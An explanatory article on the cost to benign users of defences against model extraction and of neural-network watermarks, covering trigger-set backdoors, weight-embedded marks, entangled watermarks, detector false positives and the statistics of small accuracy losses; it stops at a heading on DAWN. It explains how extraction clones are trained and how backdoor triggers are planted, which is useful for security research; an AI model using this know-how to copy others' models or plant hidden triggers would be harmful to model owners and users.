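# The accuracy and utility cost of watermarking and defending deployed models

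## What is being protected, and how the cost to users is measured

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is the training of a copy of a machine-learning model on the model's answers to queries. Researchers call the model under attack the victim model. Its owner can make copying harder, or hide a mark in the model or its answers that later serves as evidence of a copy. Either approach changes the model, its output or the service around it, which may leave benign users worse off. Benign users are people who want the answers for their own sake and don't plan to train a copy. The utility cost of a protection is whatever these users or the owner lose because of it, such as accuracy, usable confidence scores, readable text, speed, features or compute.

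Papers on such schemes often report almost no loss of utility. For example, *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) reports that its watermark had no noticeable impact on the model's primary task. The value of such a finding depends on what the researchers counted as a loss and how small a loss they could detect.

### Extraction and distillation

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the model on their own servers. A customer sends an input through an API (a programming interface), receives a prediction and often pays per query. According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on model stealing, building such a model takes data collection and labelling, expert choices of architecture and training settings, and a lot of computing time. An attacker who can reproduce the model's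 behaviour through its API avoids much of that expense.

Take an image classifier with three classes. For each picture it returns a probability vector, the list of its class probabilities, such as (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The class with the highest entry is the top label. The attacker submits a large number of pictures, stores each probability vector y next to its picture x, and trains a new network f, the clone, to reproduce the vectors. Training means lowering the loss

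H(y, f(x)) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log f(x)ᵢ

over all the stored pairs. Every entry of y enters the sum, so the clone learns from the runner-up classes as well as from the top label, and this is why many defences alter the vector. The pictures need not come from the victim's own field. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, illustrate the attack with cat photographs submitted to a classifier of dog breeds, and they note that published attacks had produced clones with up to 0.99 times the victim's accuracy.

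Extraction is a hostile use of distillation, an ordinary engineering technique in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, which is usually larger. *Isolation and Induction* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes extraction in these terms, with the victim as teacher and the clone as student. Researchers use the same terms for language models, where the student trains on text that sometimes includes a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer.

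Guo and colleagues also conclude that extraction is generally inevitable if the attacker's queries resemble the real task closely enough and the attacker can make enough of them, because the victim has to answer benign users well. A defence against copying therefore either relies on a difference between attackers and benign users or makes the service worse for both.

### Hindering a copy and proving one

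Oliynyk and colleagues divide protections into prevention and detection. They point out that detection alone cannot protect a model, because the owner only learns that somebody is stealing it or has already stolen it.

As a preventive defense, an owner can add noise to probability vectors, as in prediction poisoning, or send wrong answers only to suspicious queries, as in Adaptive Misinformation. Calibrated proof of work leaves the answers unchanged but makes them take longer to obtain. For language models, an owner can use antidistillation sampling, which produces reasoning text that is hard to learn from. The owner can also remove probabilities or reasoning traces from a commercial API, or weaken answers to flagged requests, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.

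Owners mostly use watermarks to prove that a model or its output is theirs. A watermark is a hidden mark that a statistical test can find in a model's weights, behaviour or outputs. One common method trains the model on a trigger set, a collection of secret inputs with preassigned labels that an independent model would not reproduce. DAWN uses a small number of deliberately wrong answers as the mark, and SynthID-Text places the mark in a language model's choice of words.

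*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes watermarks from an alternative, fingerprints, which are traits a model already has and that its owner records for later comparison with a suspect model. Fingerprinting often has a negligible effect on users because it adds nothing to the model. However, checking a suspect model sometimes takes thousands of queries or access to its weights. A watermark that makes a model worse for users should therefore provide better proof than a fingerprint would.

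### The defender's problem as usually written

Kariyappa and Qureshi write the aim of a defence as a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise E[Acc(clone)] subject to E[Acc(victim)] ≥ T

Both averages are taken over inputs from the victim's own task, and T is the lowest accuracy for benign users that the owner will accept in exchange for security. Kariyappa and Qureshi call defences that make this trade accuracy-constrained, in contrast to accuracy-preserving defences, which change the probabilities but not the top label. Guo and colleagues use the same problem with the same threshold, and *Model-Guardian* (2025), a more recent defence for image classifiers, also uses T as the lower limit on the victim's accuracy after degradation.

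The constraint leaves out a lot. Accuracy depends only on the top label, so an owner could scramble the rest of every probability vector and still satisfy the constraint. The average covers only inputs typical of the task, so it excludes benign users whose queries are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model was built for. It also doesn't distinguish a slight loss for everyone from a total loss for a few. Waiting time and electricity use aren't measured either.

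The formulation leaves the choice of T to the owner. An owner who sets T at 90% for a model with 94% accuracy accepts a loss of up to four percentage points, and the defence may reduce accuracy by that full amount.

### Who pays

The owner needs compute to train the model and then to answer every query. Guo and colleagues criticise defences that add a module to the running model, because the extra computation makes users wait longer and raises bills. Their own method adds no such module. It simulates an attacker's clone while the victim model is still in training, so the extra computation happens earlier, at a less visible stage.

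A protection affects all users when it alters, delays or removes part of every answer. Individual users are affected when a detector mistakes them for attackers, which is called a false positive. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe false positives as a common difficulty of defences that monitor queries. They observe that in finance, legitimate high-frequency trading can be hard to tell apart from an extraction attempt.

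Some effects of a defence are easier to notice than others. The model's owner can see the compute cost on an invoice, and a user can notice when answers arrive late. But a user who receives a deliberately wrong label has no obvious way to tell it from an ordinary mistake by the model. Customer complaints are therefore a poor guide to how much a defence that returns wrong labels harms users, so that harm has to be measured.

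### Accuracy and agreement

The most common measure is the change in test accuracy, which is the share of labelled test inputs that the model classifies correctly without protection, minus the same share with it. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) uses the test error rate to measure fidelity, meaning how closely the protected model behaves like the unprotected one on its ordinary task. (Papers on extraction often use "fidelity" to mean how closely the clone matches the victim.) *D-ADD* (2025), a defence against model stealing, likewise treats a smaller drop in the victim's accuracy on benign queries as higher utility. The measure is easy to compute and allows comparison across papers, but it doesn't show which inputs the model classifies correctly.

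Watermarking can change a model's predictions without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model is 94% accurate both before and after watermarking, so each version errs on 6% of inputs. If both versions make the same mistakes on the same inputs, they never disagree. If their mistakes fall on entirely different inputs, they disagree on 12%. With 10,000 test images, that is 1,200 images, of which 600 went from right to wrong and 600 from wrong to right.

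Agreement is the share of inputs on which the protected and unprotected models give the same answer. Measuring it requires both models and realistic inputs, but no labels. Two models with accuracies a and b can disagree on up to (1 − a) + (1 − b) of inputs, as long as that sum is below one. In *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define the preservation of utility as agreement on a test set, but they treat this as equivalent to accuracy and report accuracies of about 79% for the base model and 79.47% for the watermarked one. Those figures are consistent with the two models disagreeing on anything up to roughly 41% of images.

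*Deep Fidelity in DNN Watermarking* (Hua and Teoh, 2022) shows that watermarking can change which errors a model makes while barely changing its accuracy. The paper's classifier of handwritten digits had an accuracy of 99.47% before watermarking and 99.41% after. When the original model misclassified a 3, it was likely to label it a 5, while the watermarked model was likely to label it a 7. This matters little on the test images, since at these accuracies the models can disagree on at most 1.12% of them. Hua and Teoh are concerned about inputs that no test set covers, such as unfamiliar objects or pictures manipulated to cause errors. They propose that a watermarked model should preserve the original's internal features and decision boundaries as well as its accuracy. Only someone with access to both networks can check this stricter standard.

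They acknowledge that they trained the watermarked model in their example from scratch, with new random starting values and a new order of the data. Two runs of the same training differ even when neither contains a watermark. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports substantial disagreement, called churn, between repeated runs on three standard image collections, including on some images that a model had classified correctly. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), models with ordinary training disagreed on 10.3 to 11.9% of cases in one dataset, depending on how the researchers split the data. So a 10% disagreement between a protected and an unprotected model may not come from the protection at all. A fair test compares it with the disagreement between two unprotected runs.

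When an owner replaces a model already in service with a retrained, watermarked one, customers experience all of the disagreement between the two models, including the churn from retraining. The disagreement doesn't affect customers if the model was watermarked from its first release, because they never used the unwatermarked one.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because it counts both corrected errors and new errors as disagreements and compares only the top label.

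### How small a loss a test can detect

A test set is a sample of the inputs that users might send, and a measured accuracy varies with the luck of the draw. For an accuracy of 94% on 10,000 images the standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 percentage points.

A reported accuracy loss of 0.2 percentage points is a difference of 20 images in a test set of 10,000, which is less than one standard error. If the figure comes from a single run, the true loss could be zero, or half a point.

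Comparing two models on the same images can be more precise than this, because luck in the choice of images affects both. The standard error of the difference then depends on the number of images that exactly one of the models gets right. It is roughly the square root of that number, divided by 10,000.

| Images that only one model gets right | Standard error of the difference | Size of a 0.2-point loss in standard errors |
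|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.35 points | 0.6 |
| 200 | 0.14 points | 1.4 |
| 40 | 0.06 points | 3.2 |

The same loss of 20 images is noise in the top row but fairly solid evidence of a real drop in accuracy in the bottom row. If a paper reports only the two accuracies and not how much the errors overlap, readers can't tell which row applies.

The table covers only variation from the choice of test images. Accuracy also varies with the random seed used in training, the number that fixes the starting values and the order of the data. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found differences of 0.5% in accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, from the seed alone, and notes that computer-vision researchers widely regard a gap of that size as significant. If accuracy varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the owner would need about eight runs with protection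 and eight without before an average loss of 0.2 points reached two standard errors. That many runs would take an afternoon for a small classifier but would be infeasible for a large commercial model.

*How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (2019) reports accuracy drops of 0.14 to 0.66% and considers them within the model's acceptable performance variation. That may be correct, but a drop of the same size as the noise could also be a real loss that the experiment was too small to confirm. Small gains call for the same caution. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) found marginally higher accuracy on handwritten digits after watermarking and suggests that the watermark may have helped the model to generalise, but accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Unless repeated runs show the same pattern, chance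 explains both results.

### Altered probabilities

Many customers use more than the top label. For example, a user might accept the classifier's top label when its confidence is at least 0.5 and send every other case to a human. If the unprotected model returns (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the label is accepted automatically. Suppose a defence changes the vector to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The first class is still on top, so accuracy and agreement don't change, but the case now goes to a human. A change in the other direction would be worse, because a doubtful case would skip the human check.

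The usual measure of such changes is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to each entry. Here it is |0.60 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.35| + |0.10 − 0.25| = 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 2. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, argue that a defence should keep this distance below a small bound ε on every answer, because benign users gain a good deal from a guarantee that the vector they see is close to the true one. Since probabilities sum to one, the total increase must equal the total decrease, so no single probability can move by more than ε/2. With ε = 0.2, a confidence above 0.6 stays above 0.5, and the top label stays the same whenever it leads the runner-up by more than 0.2.

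By this measure, some defences look much more harmful to users than they do when judged by accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues found that an earlier scheme, Reverse Sigmoid, was efficient when judged by classification error but needed such a large L1 distance that they considered it unusable in practice. They raise a similar objection to withholding probabilities altogether, which leaves the top label correct but deprives benign users of the other information.

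The L1 distance does not account for how a customer uses the probabilities. A shift from (0.51, 0.30, 0.19) to (0.49, 0.31, 0.20) has a distance of 0.04 and reverses the decision of the user with the 0.5 cut-off, while a shift from (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) to (0.75, 0.13, 0.12) has a distance of 0.40 and leaves the decision unchanged. Averaging over many queries further obscures these differences, so a paper that reports L1 distances would ideally also report how many answers crossed some common thresholds.

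Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence scores match its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Calculating it requires labels and a large number of answers. A model can have a low error even if its scores are useless for picking out doubtful cases. For example, a classifier that is right 94% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.94 has an error of zero. Calibration also compares a model with the truth rather than with its unprotected version, so noise that happens to lower an overconfident model's confidence scores would count as an improvement.

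### Wrongly flagged users

When a defence flags suspicious queries, its false-positive rate is the share of benign queries it flags. Test accuracy is a poor substitute for this rate because a defence that gives wrong answers to 0.5% of benign queries lowers average accuracy by at most half a percentage point, even though the service has failed the users who sent those queries.

Whether the false-alarm rate is measured per query or per user matters a great deal. At 1% per query, a customer who sends 100 queries has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms are independent, but they seldom are. A hospital with unusual scanners may trigger the detector every day while most customers never do, and a single overall rate doesn't show that difference.

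Zhao and colleagues report that researchers commonly assess detectors by precision (the share of flagged cases that are real attacks), recall (the share of attacks caught) and a combination of the two. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If a service has 10 attackers among 10,000 users, a detector that catches all 10 and flags 1% of benign users will also flag about 100 innocent people, roughly nine in ten of everyone flagged. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of attackers and benign users, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%. These metrics also don't measure what happens to users after they are flagged, which may be anything from a short delay to a false answer or a closed account.

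Watermarking papers also use the term false-positive rate, but with a different meaning. In the framework of Liu and colleagues, it is the share of invalid ownership claims that a verifier accepts. These errors harm developers who are falsely accused of copying, so a low rate does not show that a service that flags queries rarely flags legitimate ones.

### Time, compute and the general form

Latency is the wait between query and answer. Papers often express it as a multiple of the unprotected model's computation. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, report that a key calculation in their defence takes about three additional forward passes (runs of the network on one input). Computing it directly would take one pass per class, and language models can have hundreds of thousands of classes. Such multiples vary less between machines than times in seconds do, but they omit queues and network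 delays. Average latency can also mislead, because an extra 0.1 seconds per query may mean 0.1 seconds on every query or 10 seconds on one query in a hundred, and a real-time application might tolerate only the former.

Training compute is the extra work of building the protected model, measured in processor-hours or as a multiple of ordinary training. The owner does this work once per version, whereas the work of serving the model grows with every query. Liu and colleagues also count verification, including queries, memory and human auditing, which a watermark's owner needs only when a dispute arises. A scheme that adds no training compute may still require extra work for serving or verification.

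All of these measures are instances of one general form, which Liu and colleagues write as

ΔU = U_orig − U_ID,

the utility of the original minus its utility once it carries the identifying mark. For a model, U may be benchmark accuracy, the quality with which it follows instructions, safety behaviour or latency (with the sign reversed, since less is better). For text it may be human preference or perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the wording.

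ΔU depends on the choice of U. For the vector that went from 0.60 to 0.40, ΔU is zero if U is accuracy, and positive if U is the number of cases that a customer can handle without a human. There is also no natural way to weigh a point of accuracy against a second of waiting, or the owner's electricity against a stranger's closed account, so a single total would depend on an unstated judgement about whose losses count. Zhao and colleagues note that the field has no standard framework for evaluating attacks and defences, and they call for one that includes resource overhead and effects on performance. Researchers currently choose U themselves, and most of the watermarking and defence papers above chose test accuracy.

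## Watermarks trained into an image classifier

Adi and colleagues worked out how to watermark an image classifier with a trigger set, and several later schemes build on their method or use it as a baseline. Their accuracy figures rule out a large loss from the watermark, but not a small one. Their mark seldom transfers from the victim model to a clone, and marks that do transfer have so far reduced accuracy more and required more training.

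### From secret pictures to proof of ownership

Adi and colleagues were mainly concerned with a simpler theft than extraction, in which a customer buys a trained network and then resells it or gives it away in breach of the licence. The mark therefore has to survive fine-tuning, the further training a buyer might do to adapt the network to a new purpose.

The owner first chooses the trigger set. Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract pictures and gave each a label drawn at random from the classifier's own classes, such as "automobile". Because the pictures and labels are both random, someone who learns a few of the pairs can't work out the others.

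Next, the owner trains the network on the trigger set together with the ordinary data. Adi and colleagues trained in batches of 100 pictures and added two trigger pictures to each batch. With 50,000 training pictures, an epoch (one pass through the data) has 500 batches, so the network sees each trigger picture about ten times per epoch. The owner can train from scratch, starting with random weights, or continue training a finished network with the trigger pictures added. Both methods create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that particular inputs set off. Backdoors are usually planted by attackers. They are possible because neural networks have far more adjustable weights than their task requires, which leaves room to memorise 100 exceptions.

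A secret list of pictures proves little if the owner could have written it after seeing the suspect model. The owner therefore publishes a cryptographic commitment to every picture and label beforehand. Nobody can read the pictures or labels from the commitment without the owner's help, and the owner can't change them later. In a dispute, the owner reveals them to a judge, who checks that the labels are wrong and then sends the pictures to the suspect model, which doesn't require access to its weights. If the model returns nearly all the preassigned labels, the judge accepts the claim.

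A direct copy's matches on the trigger pictures are very strong evidence of copying. Adi and colleagues' unmarked networks gave the preassigned label for 7% of the trigger pictures with ten classes and 1% with 100 classes. If an uncopied ten-class model matched each label independently with probability 0.1, the chance of it matching at least 90 out of 100 labels would be below 10⁻⁷⁷.

Once an owner reveals a trigger set to prove ownership, it can't be relied on again, because anyone who has seen it can retrain the model to forget it. An owner could embed several sets and reveal one at a time, but Adi and colleagues note that a model can't hold an unlimited number of them without losing accuracy. They also outline a version that allows any number of public proofs. It needs a trigger set about four times as large, because the owner has to reveal part of it to show that the labels are wrong.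 Their accuracy results are for a single set of 100 pictures.

### Accuracy with and without the mark

Adi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, on the similar but harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet. Every marked network gave all 100 trigger pictures their preassigned labels. Accuracy on ordinary test images was as follows.

| Dataset | No mark | Marked from scratch | Marked by further training |
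|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 73.62% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | not reported |

Accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-10 and fell slightly on the other two. On ImageNet, the share of images whose correct class was among the network's five best guesses rose from 87.11% to 87.21%. A sizeable cost would probably have lowered all of these numbers.

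The figures are less informative about small accuracy losses, because Adi and colleagues give no spread across training runs. The drop on CIFAR-100 was 0.34 percentage points, or 34 images out of 10,000. If exactly one of the two networks was right on 1,600 images, which is plausible for networks that each get about a quarter of the test wrong, the standard error of the difference is 0.40 points. The true loss could then be zero, or a little over one point. Variation between training seeds widens that range. The ImageNet comparison is also limited, because training on ImageNet takes so much computation that the researchers stopped early, and both networks ended up slightly below the accuracy that others had published for the same design.

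Given the accuracies in the table, the network marked from scratch could also classify up to 52% of the CIFAR-100 test images differently from the unmarked one.

Adi and colleagues also offer a proof that their scheme preserves the model's function. The proof assumes that the backdooring procedure leaves the model accurate on everything outside the trigger set, and the 100 pictures in that set are a negligible fraction of all possible inputs. The experiments still have to show whether real training satisfies the assumption.

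### An earlier method that marks the weights

*Embedding Watermarks* came a year before the trigger-set paper, and *WaterMAS* (2024), a more recent watermarking paper, dates the whole field from it. In this earlier work, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of bits in the weights of one layer. They averaged the layer's filters to get a list of numbers w and used a secret matrix X as the key. Bit j of the mark is

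bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

To make the bits come out as intended, they added a penalty to the training loss:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

The network learns its task and the watermark together by minimizing E₀ + λE_R, where E₀ is the ordinary loss, E_R is a penalty that is large when the bits read from the weights don't match the watermark, and λ (0.01 in the paper's experiments) sets the penalty's strength.

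An unmarked network had an error rate of 8.04% on CIFAR-10. With a 256-bit watermark, the error rate was 7.97%, 8.21% or 8.37%, depending on how the researchers built the key. They preferred the key with the lowest error, a matrix of random numbers, partly because it barely changed the distribution of the weights. The standard error of each figure is about 0.27 points, so the accuracy results alone wouldn't justify the choice.

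Uchida and colleagues included a control in their fine-tuning experiment that Adi and colleagues did not. They trained a finished network further, once with the mark and once without it. The extra training lowered the error from 8.04% to 7.66% without the mark and to 7.70% with it. The marked network's error was therefore 0.34 points lower than the original network's, but 0.04 points higher in the fair comparison, with the unmarked network that had the same extra training. The CIFAR-10 network in the table above that was marked through further training may also have improved because of the extra training, which could be hiding a small loss of accuracy from the mark.

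Uchida and colleagues also tried to write the mark into a finished network without training it on its task, by changing the weights as little as possible. Getting all 256 bits right raised the error to 10.57%, far more than chance would explain. Smaller changes to the weights kept the error at 8.52% but left about a third of the bits wrong. Embedding the mark during ordinary training avoids most of this damage, since a large network has many sets of weights that perform about equally well, and the penalty only has to steer training towards one that contains the mark. Training loses this freedom if the mark is too long. Trying to fit 2,048 bits into a layer with 1,152 averaged weights raised the error to 8.93%, while the same number of bits did no visible harm in a layer with 2,304.

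The owner needs the suspect model's weights to read such a mark, but a thief who offers the model through an API can keep them private. Extraction is a bigger problem. *RIGA* (2019), which proposes another mark of this type, points out that a weight-based mark with no effect on accuracy can't protect against it. The attacker sees only the model's answers, which don't contain the mark.

### Equal accuracy from a different model

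Hua and Teoh's stricter standard of fidelity covers features and decision boundaries as well as accuracy. To apply it, they divide a classifier into two parts. The first turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features. The second, the last layer, holds one direction per class and chooses the class whose direction best matches the features.

Their method starts from the finished network and freezes the last layer, which fixes the decision boundaries between sets of features. It then trains the rest of the network on

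loss = CE(trigger set) + β Σᵢ ‖z̃ᵢ − ẑᵢ‖²

CE is the usual classification loss, applied here only to the trigger pictures. The features of training picture i are ẑᵢ in the original network and z̃ᵢ in the marked one, so the second term grows as the two differ more. β balances learning the mark against staying close to the original network. In a second version, Hua and Teoh compare the two networks' probability vectors instead of their features.

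On CIFAR-10, the three networks were almost equally accurate: 86.44% for the original, 86.36% after ordinary fine-tuning with trigger pictures, and 86.47% after fine-tuning with the method that compares probability vectors. The average feature change was 6.29 after ordinary fine-tuning but 0.12 with the probability-vector method, which also made the average divergence between the old and new probability vectors about 60 times smaller. A customer who relies on confidence scores would have reason to prefer the network fine-tuned with that method.

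On CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 75.50% to 74.64%, while both of the new methods ended slightly above the original, at 75.73% and 75.77%. These are single figures without a spread, so the apparent gains may be due to chance. The 0.86-point loss is less likely to be, but confirming it would also take repeated runs.

Hua and Teoh also tested a penalty on any change in the weights, which keeps them close to those of the original model. On CIFAR-100 the penalty cut the total change by a factor of about 90, but accuracy fell to 72.23%, the worst result for that dataset. A small change in the weights evidently does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

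The case for their stricter standard is incomplete because they are concerned about inputs that no test set covers, but they measure feature changes on training pictures and don't test the marked networks on unfamiliar or manipulated ones. It is also hard to judge harm from feature distance. In a small network for handwritten digits, ordinary fine-tuning produced an average feature change of 29,062, while accuracy only fell from 99.32% to 99.24%. The scale depends on the network, and nobody has established how much change a user would notice. How often the marked and original networks agree on realistic inputs would be a cruder measure but easier to interpret.

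### Why the mark disappears in a clone

So far the suspect model has been a copy of the owner's file, perhaps with some changes. But a clone inherits none of the owner's weights. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) use a small example in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* to explain why an ordinary watermark is lost when a model is cloned.

Their network receives two numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, and answers 1 if the sum is above 1 and 0 otherwise. The owner adds a mark: the network must also answer 1 whenever x₂ is −1. An attacker who sends ordinary queries never sends a −1. The clone in the example learned to compute

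0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1

and to answer 1 if the result is positive. For ordinary inputs this is almost the victim's rule. For x₂ = −1 the result is always negative, so the clone answers 0 and the mark is gone. The attacker didn't have to know that the mark existed.

A real classifier behaves in much the same way. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on handwritten digits and watermarked it by adding a white square to the corner of some pictures. Ordinary digits and marked digits activated different neurons, as though the network contained two smaller ones, one for the task and one for the mark. A clone trained on ordinary digits copies the first, but its training includes no marked digits from which it could learn the second.

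According to Jia and colleagues, this separation explains both why the mark barely affects accuracy and why an attacker can easily remove it. So the figures of Adi and colleagues, even taken at face value, show only how much accuracy is lost in protecting against people who copy the file. Protection against extraction needs a mark that affects how the model handles ordinary inputs, and there is less reason to expect such a mark to leave accuracy unchanged.

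### Tying the mark to the main task

Jia and colleagues try to make the network use the same neurons to classify ordinary pictures and to recognise the watermark. The owner takes pictures from one class, or from a different dataset, adds a small trigger such as a white square, and labels them as an unrelated target class. The soft nearest neighbour loss measures how thoroughly the marked pictures mix with genuine pictures of the target class inside the network.

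The measure treats the two kinds of picture as two groups of points. The nearness of two points at distance d is e^(−d²/T), where the temperature T controls how quickly nearness fades. For each point i, let aᵢ be its total nearness to the other members of its own group and bᵢ its total nearness to all other points. With N points, the loss is

SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ)

If the groups lie far apart, almost all of a point's near neighbours belong to its own group, so each ratio is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If two equally large groups are completely mixed, each ratio is about one half and the loss is about 0.69.

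The network then trains on

L = CE − κ Σₗ SNNLₗ

where the sum runs over the layers. Because of the minus sign, training favours mixing. The owner chooses κ, and a higher value ties the mark more firmly to the task at a greater risk to accuracy. A clone that learns to recognise the target class from ordinary queries now tends to pick up the response to marked pictures as well.

To test this, Jia and colleagues let an attacker relabel the victim model's training data with that model's outputs and train a clone on it. The table compares entangled marks with ordinary ones. The last two columns give the share of marked inputs that the clone assigned to the target class, minus the share that an unmarked model assigned to it.

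| Task and network | Victim accuracy, ordinary mark | Victim accuracy, entangled mark | Mark in clone, ordinary | Mark in clone, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 99.03% | 98.91% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Fashion items, convolutional | 90.48% | 90.31% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Spoken words, recurrent | 98.11% | 97.50% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| Fashion items, ResNet | 91.64% | 88.33% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
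| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 85.82% | 85.41% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 54.11% | 53.85% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

The entangled mark survived much better in every row. Jia and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average, which they describe as modest. The ResNet for fashion items lost 3.31 points, making about 40% more errors, while the other five networks lost 0.31 points on average. Four of the six losses are smaller than the paper's reported spread in the entangled model's accuracy, so they could be noise. The fashion ResNet's loss is larger than its spread.

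Jia and colleagues attribute that result to the shortcuts in a ResNet, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Marked pictures share hardly any features with the target class, and the shortcuts help to keep the two apart. Forcing them together can make the network confuse genuine members of different classes. The mark also survived least well in ResNets, and the researchers leave scaling to complex tasks without a large loss of accuracy as an open problem.

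The 0.81 points also cover only the extra accuracy lost by entangling the watermark, since both victim models in the comparison have one. An owner deciding whether to watermark at all would have to add any accuracy lost to an ordinary watermark.

The clone of the entangled ResNet reached 88.27% on fashion items, almost exactly the victim model's accuracy, so the attacker loses hardly any more accuracy than benign users do. Entangling lowers accuracy for benign users without making the model harder to copy, and the evidence it provides helps the owner only after a theft.

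That evidence is weaker than the evidence against a direct copy. Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence, and about 30 when the clone responds to more than 23% of marked inputs. At 95% confidence, a test may wrongly accuse up to one innocent model in 20. An owner who wants to convince a court would presumably need higher confidence, and therefore more queries. A badly chosen trigger makes false accusations more likely. For example, a horizontal line near the top of a handwritten 1 makes it look like a 7, so an innocent model might give the "secret" answer by reading it as a 7. The same trigger could also make the owner's model worse at telling 1s from 7s.

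### Newer schemes

*DeepTracer* (2025) has the same aim as the entangled mark. It constructs its secret samples differently and adds a loss that couples the watermark to the main task, so that an attacker who copies the task must also learn the mark. It then keeps only the samples that make verification most reliable. The paper claims better results than existing methods against several extraction attacks and against attempts to remove the mark. Its abstract gives no figures for lost accuracy or added training time. Given the experience with ResNets, a prospective user should check these first, separately for each architecture.

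NeuralMark, the scheme in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), belongs to the other branch and marks the weights. It is meant to resist forged marks and attempts to overwrite its mark. The paper reports a 100% detection rate across a wide range of architectures with minimal impact on performance, and nearly lossless performance on two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The competing weight-based schemes in its comparison also had minimal impact, so accuracy is no longer a useful way to choose between schemes of this kind, and resistance to tampering matters more. But *RIGA*'s objection also applies to NeuralMark, because a mark that sits only in the weights can't identify a clone trained on the model's answers.

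There is therefore good evidence that marks that identify a copied file reduce accuracy only slightly, though single runs can miss small losses. For marks that survive extraction, Jia and colleagues still give the best itemised figures among these studies, and those figures depend heavily on the network.

### The cost of training

If the owner plans the mark before training starts, the method of Adi and colleagues requires little extra computation, since adding two trigger pictures to each batch of 100 means processing about 2% more pictures. The penalty used by Uchida and colleagues adds even less. For a 256-bit mark in 576 averaged weights, reading the bits takes about 147,000 multiplications per training step, whereas the marked layer alone needs about 38 million to process a single picture.

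Watermarking an existing model by training from scratch means repeating all of the original training. Uchida and colleagues noted in 2017 that a very deep network could take several weeks to train on ImageNet. Retraining also causes churn, meaning that the new model's predictions differ from the old one's on some inputs.

Fine-tuning avoids most of this computation if it is short. In one experiment with handwritten digits, Hua and Teoh ran the feature-preserving method for 20 epochs and the probability-preserving method for 50, while the original network trained for up to 100. They added four trigger pictures to every batch of 32, which made each epoch about an eighth longer. The method also needs the original network's output for every training picture, which means running that network again or storing its results. In the experiments of Uchida and colleagues, however, fine-tuning took as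 many epochs as the original training.

A mark that takes less training to add may also be easier to remove. Adi and colleagues found that marks trained into a network from scratch withstood later fine-tuning at least as well as marks added to a finished network, and often much better. Hua and Teoh saw the same on CIFAR-100. After 50 epochs of further training on ordinary pictures, a network marked from scratch still gave all the preassigned labels, while one marked by fine-tuning with a frozen last layer gave only 1.2% of them. The owner of a finished model must therefore choose between fine-tuning, which takes less training and can keep the model close to the version customers know, and retraining, which gives a longer-lasting mark. Hua and Teoh expect fine-tuning to be the more practical option as models get bigger.

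Entangled marks require the most computation of the methods considered here. Jia and colleagues recommend a set of marked data about half the size of the ordinary training set and estimate that training takes 1.5 to 2 times the usual computation. They derive this estimate from the volume of data, so it probably leaves out some of the work. The owner has to train a model for each setting tried, and in a broad search on the spoken-word task, many settings produced almost no mark in the clone. The results in the table also relied on an optional step that uses a separate, unmarked model to refine the marked pictures, and an owner without one would need to train it. The extra computation matters little for a small classifier, but for a large model a factor of two could easily decide whether to use the method.

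*Free Fine-tuning* (2022) describes a plug-and-play scheme that doesn't change the target model's parameters, so the owner doesn't have to retrain or fine-tune the model, and the original network keeps its features and decision boundaries. The watermark must then come from something outside those parameters, such as an added component that responds to the secret inputs. Someone has to build that component, it may add computation to every query, and it would change an ordinary user's answer if it responded to the wrong input.

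The plug-and-play approach can also fail to mark clones. If the added part doesn't change the answers to ordinary queries, an attacker who collects those answers gets the same ones the unmarked model would give, and a clone trained on them won't contain the watermark. DAWN avoids this by putting the watermark in the answers as the service returns them, which requires no change to the model's training.

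## DAWN, a watermark made of deliberately wrong answers

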